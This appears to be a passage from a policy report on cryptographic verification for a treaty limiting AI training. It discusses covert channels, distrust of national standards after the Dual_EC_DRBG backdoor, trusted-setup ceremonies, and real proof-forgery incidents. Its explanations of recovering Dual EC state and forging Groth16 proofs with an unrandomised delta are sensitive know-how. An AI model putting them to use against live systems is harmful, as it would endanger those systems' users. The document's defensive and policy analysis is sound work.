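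A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message closes this channel, although the timing of messages or the last digits of a noisy measurement could still carry a few hidden bits. Zero-knowledge proofs cannot work this way because they need randomness to hide the host's data. They are also much larger than signatures. A FlashProve proof is about 18.8 megabytes, so hiding one bit in each kilobyte would leak about 2,350 bytes, roughly a page of text. If China ran proving software written in the United States, that software could leak a page about a Chinese algorithm inside a valid proof.

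China could avoid this by writing its own proving software and supplying its own random numbers. The United States would have little reason to object, because soundness does not depend on an honest prover. Simmons could not give the host the same control over the sensor, because a host that controlled the signing key could have forged the data. The keys in devices that would fingerprint traffic in a data centre also have to stay out of the host's control, so the host should insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message and check every message before it leaves.

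## Distrust of national cryptographic standards after Dual_EC_DRBG

Even if two rival states each write their own proof software, the programs must use the same cryptographic primitives, and many of the common ones are American standards. A government that suspects a hidden weakness in them can cite Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2006.

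### How the back door works

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody else can predict. It collects a little real randomness from the computer, and a generator uses this to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret internal state, and anyone who learns the state can calculate the numbers that follow.

Dual EC does this with points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two points on such a curve to get a third, so *sQ* means adding the point *Q* to itself until there are *s* copies. Calculating *sQ* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *sQ* to *s* when *s* is large. The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*. If the secret state is *s*, the generator computes

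output = x(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(*sP*)

where x() means the first coordinate of a point.

Some number *d* must exist such that *P* = *dQ*. Nobody can feasibly work it out from the two points, but whoever created *Q* by multiplying *P* by a secret number knows it. That person needs to see only one output of 30 bytes and a little of the next. There are 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. For each one, the curve's equation gives a candidate for the full point *R* = *sQ*, and multiplying by *d* gives

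*dR* = *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state. If *d* were 3 and *s* were 5, *R* would be 5*Q*, and 3*R* would be 15*Q*, which is the same point as 5*P*. The next few bytes of output show which candidate is right.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) summarises tests on software for encrypted web connections. The researchers did not know the NSA's *d*, so they replaced the standard's points with their own. A cluster of 16 processors took under three seconds to break a connection made with one version of the American company RSA Security's BSAFE. Another version took up to 64 minutes, and Microsoft's software took about three hours when the attacker had recorded only one connection.

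### How it became a standard

In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC_DRBG at a NIST workshop, where the point *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that it could have been generated differently, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. NIST later told users how to generate their own points, but advised them not to, and certified only products that used the NSA's points.

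The United States also brought Dual EC into an international standard. In a 2003 vote at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft on random number generators that did not include Dual EC. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing it in 2005.

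Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson gave the public warning in August 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They pointed out that a number linking *P* and *Q* must exist and that the standard did not state how *Q* was derived. They did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified NSA memos, leaked by Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that month, and dropped it from a draft of the standard in 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Nobody outside the NSA has seen *d*. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the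 agency wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points, which is hard to reconcile with the certification rule.

An attacker can take over a back door by replacing the number that controls it. Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own *Q*, and in December 2015 it announced that unknown attackers had inserted unauthorised code. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) found that one change replaced *Q*, which let the attackers decrypt traffic they had merely recorded. Juniper had intended to hide Dual EC's output by running it through a second generator, but a programming error prevented that generator from running. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the attack to a Chinese state hacking group. If that is right, an NSA design helped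 a rival state read American companies' traffic.

A host proving facts about its training run can avoid this danger by choosing its own random number generator. It has less freedom over hash functions and signature schemes, because the inspecting party must also accept them.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published two families of ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, in summer 2013, shortly before the Dual EC reports. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* notes that the agency had published no security analysis or explanation of its design criteria, which cryptographers normally expect with a new cipher. Ashur and Luykx (2018) write in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* that the NSA kept refusing to explain its design decisions. The NSA released a rationale in 2017, after strong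 opposition, but they say many questions remained open.

The NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. After Dual EC, this statement gave little reassurance, since a dishonest agency would have made it too. Reuters reported in 2017 that opponents of the ciphers included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all close partners of the United States. ISO rejected the ciphers for its lightweight cryptography standard in April 2018.

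The rejection was partial. In November 2018 ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different ISO committee is responsible for such tags.

This dispute is more instructive for a verification treaty than Dual EC, because nobody had found a flaw in either cipher. If friendly governments would not accept an unexplained NSA design for small devices, China is unlikely to rely on one for evidence about American data centres.

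### Constants with a public derivation

Critics of Dual EC wanted every constant in a standard to come with a public derivation. SHA-256, for example, takes its 64 round constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. NIST could likewise have derived *Q* by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody would have known *d*.

Derivations are less reassuring for the curves themselves. The main constant of NIST's P-256 curve is derived from a random-looking seed whose origin nobody has explained. A designer who secretly knew of a weakness affecting one curve in a million could find a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. Brainpool, a German-led group, therefore based its seeds on the digits of π and *e*.

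Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, show that even with such seeds, a designer can still choose which famous number to use, how to turn its digits into bytes, which hash function to apply and what to do when the first attempt gives an unsuitable curve. Twenty such yes-or-no decisions give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, just over a million, and many of them look natural. To illustrate this, they derived a curve from the cosine of 1 and got a constant that contains the string "BADA55". They estimate that rules like Brainpool's would let an attacker exploit a weakness that affects only one curve in a million.

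The BADA55 method helps only a designer who already knows of a weakness that others have missed. It would not have made the Dual EC back door possible if *Q* had to be derived by hashing, because a designer with a million ways to derive *Q* would still have to solve the hard problem to find *d* for any of them.

Two states could remove most of the freedom by choosing the seed together. Each would publish the fingerprint of a random number, and once both fingerprints were public, they would reveal their numbers and combine them. If either number is truly random, so is the result. A state that disliked the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, but everyone would see the refusal. The states would also have to agree on the rest of the procedure beforehand.

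### Chinese and Russian standards

The same doubts apply to other countries' constants. In *Standardization for the black hat*, Bernstein (2016) sarcastically credits "inspirational previous work" to standards bodies including NIST and the French and Chinese cipher authorities.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | SHA-2, SHA-3 | SM3 | Streebog |
| Block cipher | AES | SM4 | Kuznyechik |
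| Elliptic-curve signature | ECDSA | SM2 | GOST R 34.10-2012 |

China published no derivation for the main constant of its SM2 curve, so a foreign government has at least as much reason to question that curve as China has to question P-256. China also published SM4 without explaining its substitution table, which replaces each byte with another and largely determines the cipher's strength. Researchers found in 2007 that the table uses the same algebraic operation as the table in AES. This is fairly reassuring, because cryptographers have studied that operation for decades.

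ISO standards include all three Chinese algorithms, according to the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). However, under China's Cryptography Law these are "commercial" algorithms, for information that involves no state secrets. Separate classes of cryptography protect state secrets, and their details are also secret. If a treaty covered military data centres, a Chinese operator would need an exemption or a special ruling before it could publish a commitment to a classified model. The United States would need something similar because the NSA decides which algorithms may protect the country's most sensitive systems, although the NSA publishes its list.

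China may also soon set more detailed cryptography rules for civilian operators. ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a standards committee issued a draft on 20 November with technical requirements for sectors such as communications, energy, finance and the defence industry. If Beijing applied these requirements to AI data centres, a treaty that relied only on SHA-256 might conflict with Chinese rules.

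Russia's hash function Streebog and block cipher Kuznyechik share one substitution table. Their designers did not describe how they made it and claimed to have generated it randomly. Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko had found two ways to break the table down into simpler parts. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin (2019) then found a third, much simpler description, which he argues must be the one the designers used. The table belongs to a small family closely related to logarithms in finite fields. The number of possible tables has 507 digits, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly fall outside that family. The designers told ISO's working group that they had enforced no secret structure and that any table has many representations. The second point is true but does not explain why this table has such a short representation.

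Nobody has published an attack that uses the structure in the S-box. *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, a message from Perrin to an internet research group, calls for a renewed analysis of both algorithms. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* explains why disclosure matters even without an attack. The S-box could interact badly with another part of the cipher, and analysts might miss this unless they know how the S-box is built. This case is worse than that of Simon and Speck in one respect, because the Russian designers gave an explanation of the S-box that appears to be false.

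### Separate post-quantum standards

A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve systems in the table, so governments are replacing them. In August 2024, NIST finalised its first three post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The United States aims to complete its migration by 2035, but on 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of its most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

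China's standards institute announced its own competition in February 2025 and accepted new proposals for public-key algorithms and hash functions from October 2025 until the end of April 2026, with updates allowed until June. The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* (2026) describes a preference for "structureless" lattices. The American ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but might also help an attacker. The Standard's *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security* reports that a Chinese security company told investors that China had not yet released its standards in early December 2026.

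The first round of the competition shows why the parties should not build a treaty on new designs. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers published 104 findings in three days in September 2026. Many were programming errors that an AI-assisted search found, but others, on the second day, broke five of the designs outright. This is little evidence of a weakness particular to Chinese cryptography, because in 2022 researchers also broke two prominent candidates in NIST's competition, one in about an hour on a single processor core.

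Russia's cryptographic standards committee is working on its own algorithms, and the candidates include Hypericum, a signature scheme built on Streebog. Vietnam is taking a middle course, with three draft standards published in October 2026: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and a signature scheme called HB-PQSign. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam avance ses pions dans la cryptographie post-quantique* describes HB-PQSign as a Vietnamese development that draws on SPHINCS+, the basis of the American SLH-DSA, with security parameters under local control. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam công bố 3 dự thảo tiêu chuẩn mật mã* quotes a Vietnamese official warning that any dependence carries a risk of outside control and intrusion.

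The programmes overlap more than the list of standards suggests. Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* lists Jintai Ding, who works at a Chinese university, as one of the inventors of ML-KEM. His university says his team has also broken several candidates in the American competition.

The parties can avoid much of this divergence in proofs about training runs. A proof system can use hash functions alone, and these withstand quantum computers far better than elliptic curves do. Signatures can also rely on hash functions alone, as SLH-DSA, Hypericum and HB-PQSign do, so engineers could build one design with SHA-256 and another with SM3. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, which is no problem for a device that reports once an hour. But the signer chooses part of each signature in a way the host cannot check, so a monitoring device could use that part to leak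 secrets by the method Simmons discovered.

### Combining primitives

A joint proof system could start with primitives that leave their designers little freedom. The prime in Solberg's proofs is 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1. Few other primes of that size have this form, which makes computation fast. But hash functions always contain some constants, and deriving them simply cannot rule out a weakness elsewhere in the design.

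The parties can protect themselves further by using an American and a Chinese primitive together, in such a way that a cheat has to break both. This works for some combinations and fails for others that look just as good:

| Combination | What happens if one of the two is broken |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and SM3 fingerprints of the same record, side by side | The host still cannot swap the record |
| SHA-256 applied to the SM3 fingerprint | If SM3 is the broken one, the host can swap the record |
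| The two fingerprints merged into one by adding their bits (XOR) | There is no general guarantee |
| Two signatures, both required | Nobody can forge the pair |
| AES encryption followed by SM4, with independent keys | The data stay secret |
| Random numbers from two independent generators, merged by XOR | The result stays unpredictable |
| Two complete proofs, both required | A false claim still fails, but the host's secrets may leak |

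The first two rows differ because SHA-256 is applied to different inputs. Suppose the host knows two records with the same SM3 fingerprint. If the parties apply SHA-256 to that fingerprint, both records give the same result, and the host could swap them unnoticed. If the parties publish both the SM3 and SHA-256 fingerprints of the record itself, the SHA-256 fingerprints will differ and expose the swap. The pair is about as strong as the stronger of the two functions, but not much stronger. Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that finding a collision in such a pair takes about 2<sup>135</sup> steps, compared with 2<sup>128</sup> for one hash function alone and the 2<sup>256</sup> one might hope for.

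The last row is more difficult because the inspecting party is safe as long as one proof is sound, but the host is safe only if neither leaks. Adding a Chinese proof to an American one therefore creates a second way for the host's secrets to leak. Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali described a solution for the commitments in 1996. The host picks a long random string, say 2,048 bits, and publishes its fingerprints under both hash functions. These fingerprints can reveal at most 512 bits about the string, however badly the functions are designed. The host uses the remaining randomness to mask the fingerprints of its training record. The record then stays hidden even if both hash functions are bad, and the host cannot swap it if either is good. The parties would still need to design the rest of the proof so that its secrecy does not depend on the hash functions.

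Two proofs also have to cover the same chain of evidence. If a network tap fingerprints traffic only with SHA-256, a host that has broken SHA-256 can create false records that match the fingerprints. A valid SM3 proof of those records would not reveal that they are false, so the tap would have to use both functions. Every extra component can also fail by accident, and an honest host with a bug in its SM3 software would fail the joint test.

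### What combinations cost

The overhead of using two hash functions depends mainly on whether the hashing takes place outside the proof's equations or inside them. It is small if the hashing takes place outside. To reveal one record out of a million, the host would send 1,280 bytes of fingerprints instead of 640, and ordinary processors compute both functions quickly. Even running two complete proofs would only double the work, raising Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate for sampled proofs from 2–10% of the cost of training to at most 4–20%.

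Proving that a standard hash function was computed correctly takes a lot of computation. SHA-256 mixes individual bits, and a proof system has to represent each of these operations with arithmetic on large numbers, so hashing 64 bytes takes roughly 27,000 equations in a common format. SM3 has a similar structure and should need about as many. A 400-gigabit network cable carries 50 billion bytes a second, so proving that the host has hashed one second of its traffic correctly would take about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> equations. At ten million equations a second, one chip would need 24 days, or 48 days if the proof also covered a second hash function.

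Cryptographers have designed hash functions specifically for proofs. One of them, Poseidon, needs only about 240 equations for the same 64 bytes, but it dates from 2019 and has had far less scrutiny than SHA-256. The parties could use SHA-256 and SM3 for all hashing outside the equations and, where possible, let a computer in the neutral data centre check the traffic directly. This would reduce their reliance on a newer hash function, but they would again need some of the trust in hardware that the proofs were supposed to replace.

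### The case for using AES and SHA-2 alone

Rival countries already use the same algorithms, which may make all this seem unnecessary. Chinese and Russian companies routinely rely on AES and SHA-2 for internet connections. Two Belgians designed AES, and NIST chose it in 2000 from 15 candidates in an open competition. SHA-2 is a stronger example because the NSA designed it. Nobody has published a collision for the full function in 25 years of trying, although finding one would make a researcher famous.

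Hash functions are also less worrying than Dual EC for a technical reason. The Dual EC back door needed a secret number linking two public points, and SHA-2 has no such pair. Sabotaging a hash function is still possible in principle. In 2014 researchers altered the constants of SHA-1, an older function that was already weak, and produced a version with collisions they had chosen. But the constants of SHA-2 have a public derivation, and thousands of specialists would have had to miss any weakness hidden in the function.

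Everyday use of cryptographic standards is weaker evidence about whether governments would trust them. Banks and shops accept AES because it protects them from criminals, and most would lose little if the NSA could read a payment. A state that relied on a cryptographic proof about a rival's AI programme would be exposed to the best attack the rival knew, including one kept secret for a single important occasion.

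Events in late 2026 strengthen this worry. On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then supported the call to upgrade encryption. These statements show that Washington can learn of a weakness from American companies before other governments do, though nothing in them suggests that SHA-2 is broken. Beijing may have the same advantage. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers in Finland and China who used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum technologies, 25 of them critical.

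SHA-256 alone would probably be enough for proofs about commercial data centres. But adding SM3 outside the equations takes so little extra work that the parties hardly need to agree on whether SHA-256 is enough. Each government could then tell its own security agencies that the evidence does not depend on the rival's algorithm.

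## Generating proof parameters jointly

The most compact proof systems need a trusted setup as well as an agreed hash function. In a trusted setup, public parameters are computed from a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Groth16, one of the most widely used systems, produces proofs of 128 bytes, according to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, and a longer computation does not make them longer.

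### What the secret number can do

These systems turn the host's computation into polynomials and check them at one secret point, *s*. The parameters hide *s* in multiples of a point *G* on an elliptic curve: *sG*, *s*<sup>2</sup>*G*, *s*<sup>3</sup>*G* and so on. According to *Lite-PoT* (2025), the number of powers of *s* limits how complex a statement the host can prove. As with Dual EC, working back from *sG* to *s* is infeasible, but the host can calculate with the points. If its polynomial is 3*x* + 1, it computes 3(*sG*) + *G*, which commits it to the polynomial's value at *s*.

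Suppose *s* is 105. Then 3*x* + 1 equals 316 at *x* = *s*, so the host publishes 316*G*. But 2*x* + 106 also equals 316 there, and the two polynomials agree nowhere else. A host that knows *s* can find such a pair immediately, which lets it commit to one record and later prove statements about another. It has practically no chance of finding a pair without knowing *s*, which could be any of more than 10<sup>76</sup> numbers.

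Knowing *s* does not reveal anyone's data. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* describes the secrecy of such proofs as unconditional, even if the setup was compromised. The host should still check that the parameters have the right form, since malformed ones might weaken this protection.

The danger therefore falls mainly on the inspecting party. If Washington knew the secret *s*, it could send Beijing false proofs about American data centres, but it would learn nothing extra from Chinese proofs. An honest host also has an interest in a sound setup, though a smaller one, because nobody would believe its proofs if the secret might have leaked.

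### Three contributors

In a setup ceremony, several contributors build *s* as a product of their own secrets, so that nobody ever knows the whole number. Suppose the United States, China and a third state take part, and choose 3, 5 and 7:

| Contributor | Secret | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | *G* | *G* |
| United States | 3 | 3*G* | 9*G* |
| China | 5 | 15*G* | 225*G* |
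| Third state | 7 | 105*G* | 11,025*G* |

The United States multiplies the first point by 3 and the second by 3<sup>2</sup>, publishes the results and destroys its secret. China multiplies the published points by 5 and 5<sup>2</sup> without learning the American number, and the third state does the same with 7. The final parameters are the original points multiplied by *s* = 105 and its square, but no computer has ever held 105 itself.

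China also has to show that it built on the American points. It publishes 5*H*, where *H* is a fixed point in a second group. An operation called a pairing combines a point from each group and multiplies their hidden numbers, so anyone can confirm that 3*G* paired with 5*H* gives the same result as 15*G* paired with *H*. If China had discarded the American contribution and published, say, 20*G*, it could not have produced the matching multiple of *H* without knowing the 3. A similar test confirms that 225 is the square of 15.

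If the United States and the third state later pool their secrets, they know only that *s* is 21 times a number that could still be anything. The parameters are therefore sound if at least one contributor chose its secret unpredictably and destroyed it.

The last contributor could still try many secrets and publish the result it liked best. *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) describes a remedy called a random beacon. This is a public value that nobody can know before a set date, and the organisers multiply it in at the end. One ceremony used a future Bitcoin block, hashed 2<sup>42</sup> times. Rival governments might prefer another of Bottinelli's examples, the results of several national lotteries.

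Groth16 also needs a second phase of the same kind for each set of equations. The powers of *s* from the first phase work for any rule up to a certain size, but the contributors have to multiply fresh secrets into the parameters for each rule.

### Ceremonies since 2016

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who paid whom and how much. Anyone who knew its setup secret could have created counterfeit money without detection, so in October 2016 six people in different places each generated a share of the secret. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes how they bought new computers, removed the wireless hardware and never connected them to a network. They carried messages to and from the computers on write-once discs, which preserved evidence of everything that went in.

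One of the six, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, complained that all six computers ran identical software that nobody had independently audited, so one backdoor could have compromised every participant at once. He also pointed out that the six could never prove to anyone else that they had not colluded. Zooko Wilcox, the company's chief executive and another participant, conceded that they could have faked everything "as a stage-magic trick".

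The 2016 protocol required organisers to fix the participants in advance, and participants to guard their secrets until everyone had finished. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers (2017) removed both requirements, so a contributor can now arrive, add a secret, destroy it and leave. Zcash's next ceremony, the Powers of Tau, collected 87 contributions between November 2017 and April 2018. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* (2018) reports that one contributor wrote a separate version of the software in another programming language. Two others took radioactive material up in a plane to generate their random numbers. CoinDesk's *Latest Zcash Ceremony Used Chernobyl Waste* (2018) identifies the material as graphite from the Chernobyl reactor. The Zcash Foundation (2018), which hosted the ceremony, encouraged such variety because it made a single attack unlikely to work on everyone. Over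 90 contributions followed in the second phase.

Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, held a much larger ceremony in 2023, with 141,416 contributions in 208 days. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) acknowledges that many came from linked addresses, so the number of people was smaller. Duplicates do no harm, because one honest contribution is enough to keep the parameters secure. States could learn more from the preparation, which included two outside audits and a choice of independently written programs in several languages. According to the foundation's schedule, work on the central server began in May 2022, eight months before the ceremony opened.

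### Where false proofs have come from

No contributor to these ceremonies is known to have kept a secret and forged proofs with it. The known failures have come from mistakes in the setup procedure, in how people used it, and in the statements they were proving.

*Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the Zcash company, noticed a mathematical mistake in the procedure behind the 2016 ceremony while preparing a conference talk on 1 March 2018. The procedure generated extra numbers that honest users never needed, but that would let a cheat turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The company had published these numbers in the ceremony's transcript, so anyone who downloaded it could have forged proofs, even though all six participants had destroyed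 their secrets.

Electric Coin Company (2019) reports that only four people knew of the flaw at first. They removed the transcript, claimed it had been deleted by accident, and quietly fixed the problem in a planned upgrade that October. The company told the public in February 2019 and said it had found no sign of counterfeiting. Experts had missed the mistake for years, including in a 2015 analysis that found a different error in the same paper. An intelligence agency that discovered such a flaw in a treaty's parameters might exploit it and keep it secret for much longer.

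Two small cryptocurrency projects, Veil and Foom, failed in 2026 because their developers never ran the last step of the setup. In simplified form, a Groth16 proof is valid if

*ab* = *αβ* + *vγ* + *cδ*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are hidden numbers in the proof, *v* depends on the public claim, and the setup fixes the Greek letters. The software starts with *γ* and *δ* equal, and contributors are supposed to multiply fresh secrets into *δ*. If nobody does, a forger can copy *α* and *β* from the public parameters to use as *a* and *b*, and choose *c* = −*v*. The last two terms cancel, so the proof passes whatever it claims. zkSecurity reports that an attacker emptied Veil of 2.9 ether, about $5,000. Friendly hackers withdrew Foom's funds before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4 million, while Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* counts $320,000 on one network and $1.84 million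 on another. Anyone could have discovered the problem beforehand by comparing two public numbers.

A proof system that failed at Google is closer to what a training cap would require. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced a more efficient way to break elliptic curves with a quantum computer. They kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of how many operations it needed. The security firm Trail of Bits then produced a false proof that Google's checker accepted, as described in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). The false proof put the number of the most resource-intensive operations at zero, although the design it covered performed nearly six million of them.

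The problem was in the program that counted the operations, not in the setup. A bug let certain malformed instructions run without being counted. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claim still stands. But a program that counts training operations could fail in the same way, and a host would have a strong incentive to look for the bug.

### Washington, Beijing and a third state

A ceremony between states could closely follow the Powers of Tau. The parties would first publish the equations and the format of the parameters. Each government would then write its own software, make its contribution on its own computer and destroy that computer. Afterwards, it would check every contribution and confirm that the final parameters include the one it made. Bottinelli says a contribution can take several hours and involve dozens of gigabytes of data, which almost any government could manage.

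No government would need to send observers to a rival's site, as the United States did for the AVNG, the Russian-built plutonium detector. If China kept its number, or even published it, the United States would still be safe as long as it had destroyed its own. Each country would have to trust only itself and the mathematics, which everyone can examine.

A state that trusts only itself must still handle its own number carefully. China could keep its number in the hope of stealing the American one, so each contributor should destroy its number as soon as it has finished. An instruction to erase the number may not be enough. Bottinelli warns that compilers, the tools that translate source code for the computer, sometimes remove such instructions. A number that a rival could predict would be as bad as one that leaked. A government that used its rival's software would give up most of the benefit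 of taking part.

A third state that stays out has to assume that Washington and Beijing do not collude. This is usually safe to assume of rivals, but the two might both want to deceive everyone else, for example if both were secretly breaking a cap that they were pressing other countries to accept. Todd's complaint applies here, since no number of videos or attestations would prove that they had not pooled their secrets. The third state's best protection is to contribute. If its government is unwilling, a domestic university could contribute instead, and the government would then have to trust only the university.

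A state that joins the treaty later can multiply its own secret into the existing powers of *s*. However, with Groth16 the parties would have to repeat the second phase, and the new member could not rely on earlier proofs unless the hosts regenerated them.

A refusal by China or the United States to contribute would be more serious. The other parties could generate the parameters without that country, but it would then have good grounds to reject every proof that followed. It could abstain precisely to keep that excuse for later. The parties could weaken the excuse by holding a place open for it until the treaty took effect.

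States could not avoid the negotiations by adopting Ethereum's parameters, because those are too small. The largest set covers 32,768 powers, roughly enough to prove that someone has correctly hashed 64 bytes with SHA-256.

### New rules and quantum computers

Under Groth16, each change to the treaty's equations would require repeating the second phase. The work increases with the number of sets of equations. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Zkopru Trusted Setup Completed* (2021) describes a ceremony for 16 sets, in which 369 people made over 5,000 contributions in 22 days. So many attempts failed that the organisers gave people an extra week. A few governments could work faster than a crowd of volunteers, but any of them could delay an urgent correction by refusing to contribute, because a government that hadn't contributed would have no reason to trust the corrected proofs.

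Universal systems such as PLONK avoid this problem. They need only one ceremony, and anyone can derive the parameters for a new rule from the ceremony's results by a public calculation. *On the death of the trusted setup*, a developer's essay, argues that running a ceremony costs far more than the difference in cost between Groth16 and PLONK proofs, though the developer admits to still shipping software that uses Groth16. Another option is to run the ceremony for equations that describe a general-purpose processor, then write each rule as a program for it. Google's proof used this approach. It makes changing the rules easy, but the host has to prove every step the processor takes, which requires much more computation.

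Neither option protects the secret from a large quantum computer, which could work out *s* from the published parameters even if every contributor had destroyed their secret. Babbush and colleagues call this an "on-setup" attack. The attacker would need the quantum computer only once, and could then forge proofs on ordinary machines for as long as the parties kept using those parameters.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a common 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. Such a computer would be far larger than any publicly known machine, but a government that built one might not announce it. The data behind the host's old proofs would remain secret, and proofs the inspecting party received before such a computer existed would remain good evidence.

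### Proofs without a ceremony

Transparent proof systems have no secret number, so there is nothing to destroy or steal. The systems most suitable for a treaty rely on a hash function instead. The parties still have to choose the function, and someone who could break it might forge proofs.

| | Groth16 | Universal (PLONK) | Transparent, hash-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremonies | One general, plus one for each set of equations | One | None |
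| Typical proof size | 128 bytes | Under a kilobyte | Tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Inspecting party relies on | One honest contributor and an elliptic curve | One honest contributor and an elliptic curve | A hash function |
| After a large quantum computer | Its owner can forge proofs | Its owner can forge proofs | Probably still sound |

Groth16 remains popular because no later system has made proofs as efficient to check, according to RareSkills' *Groth16 Explained*. That efficiency matters for a cryptocurrency, where thousands of computers check each proof and users pay for the space it occupies. A treaty has far fewer checkers. If 1,000 data centres each sent 100 proofs of 200 kilobytes a month, the total would be 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. With FlashProve proofs of 18.8 megabytes, it would be about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

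Short proofs are slightly more secure for the host, because 128 bytes leave little room for a hidden message, though a host that writes its own proving software hardly needs this protection. Groth16's secrecy also does not depend on a hash function, whereas a transparent proof's secrecy may, unless its designers guard against a leak.

A ceremony is politically attractive because a Chinese minister could say that the parameters are safe since Chinese engineers destroyed part of the secret, without having to vouch for an American hash function. But the minister's successors and every state that stayed out would also have to believe that the engineers destroyed it. With a transparent system, they could check the parameters themselves at any time. If they distrusted the hash function, the parties could require separate proofs based on SHA-256 and SM3.

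Diplomats would therefore give up very little by choosing a transparent system, and they would not have to negotiate over contributors, beacons and repeat ceremonies. Groth16 might still be useful if a proof had to pass through a very slow channel, such as a sealed device that is allowed to send only a few hundred bytes a day.

A transparent system would not protect the parties from mistakes in their own equations. Zcash's newest private payment system, Orchard, uses proofs that need no trusted setup. In May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby found an error in its equations that had let anyone create unlimited counterfeit money since May 2022. He had help from Opus 4.8, an AI model Anthropic had released the day before. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) think it unlikely that anyone exploited the error, but say that cryptography alone cannot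 show whether anyone did, because the proofs hide the evidence.

An inspecting party that found such an error would not know which of the host's past proofs were false. If the treaty had required the host to keep the committed records, the inspecting party could ask for new proofs of them under corrected equations. Shielded Labs, the organisation that hired Hornby, is now trying to prove mathematically that Orchard's equations contain no further mistakes. States could do the same for a treaty's equations before relying on them. The engineers they would otherwise assign to a ceremony would be well qualified to help.

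## How on-site inspection became acceptable in arms control

No proof system can detect chips that a host has not declared, so the inspecting party will sometimes have to send people to look for them. The Soviet Union resisted such inspections for forty years, arguing that they amounted to licensed espionage. It then accepted inspectors in two agreements, in September 1986 and December 1987.

### The Baruch Plan

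In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear plants and inspect the rest, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. OSTI's *International Control* notes that Baruch's one major change to an earlier American draft was to demand "immediate and certain" punishment that no state could veto in the Security Council.

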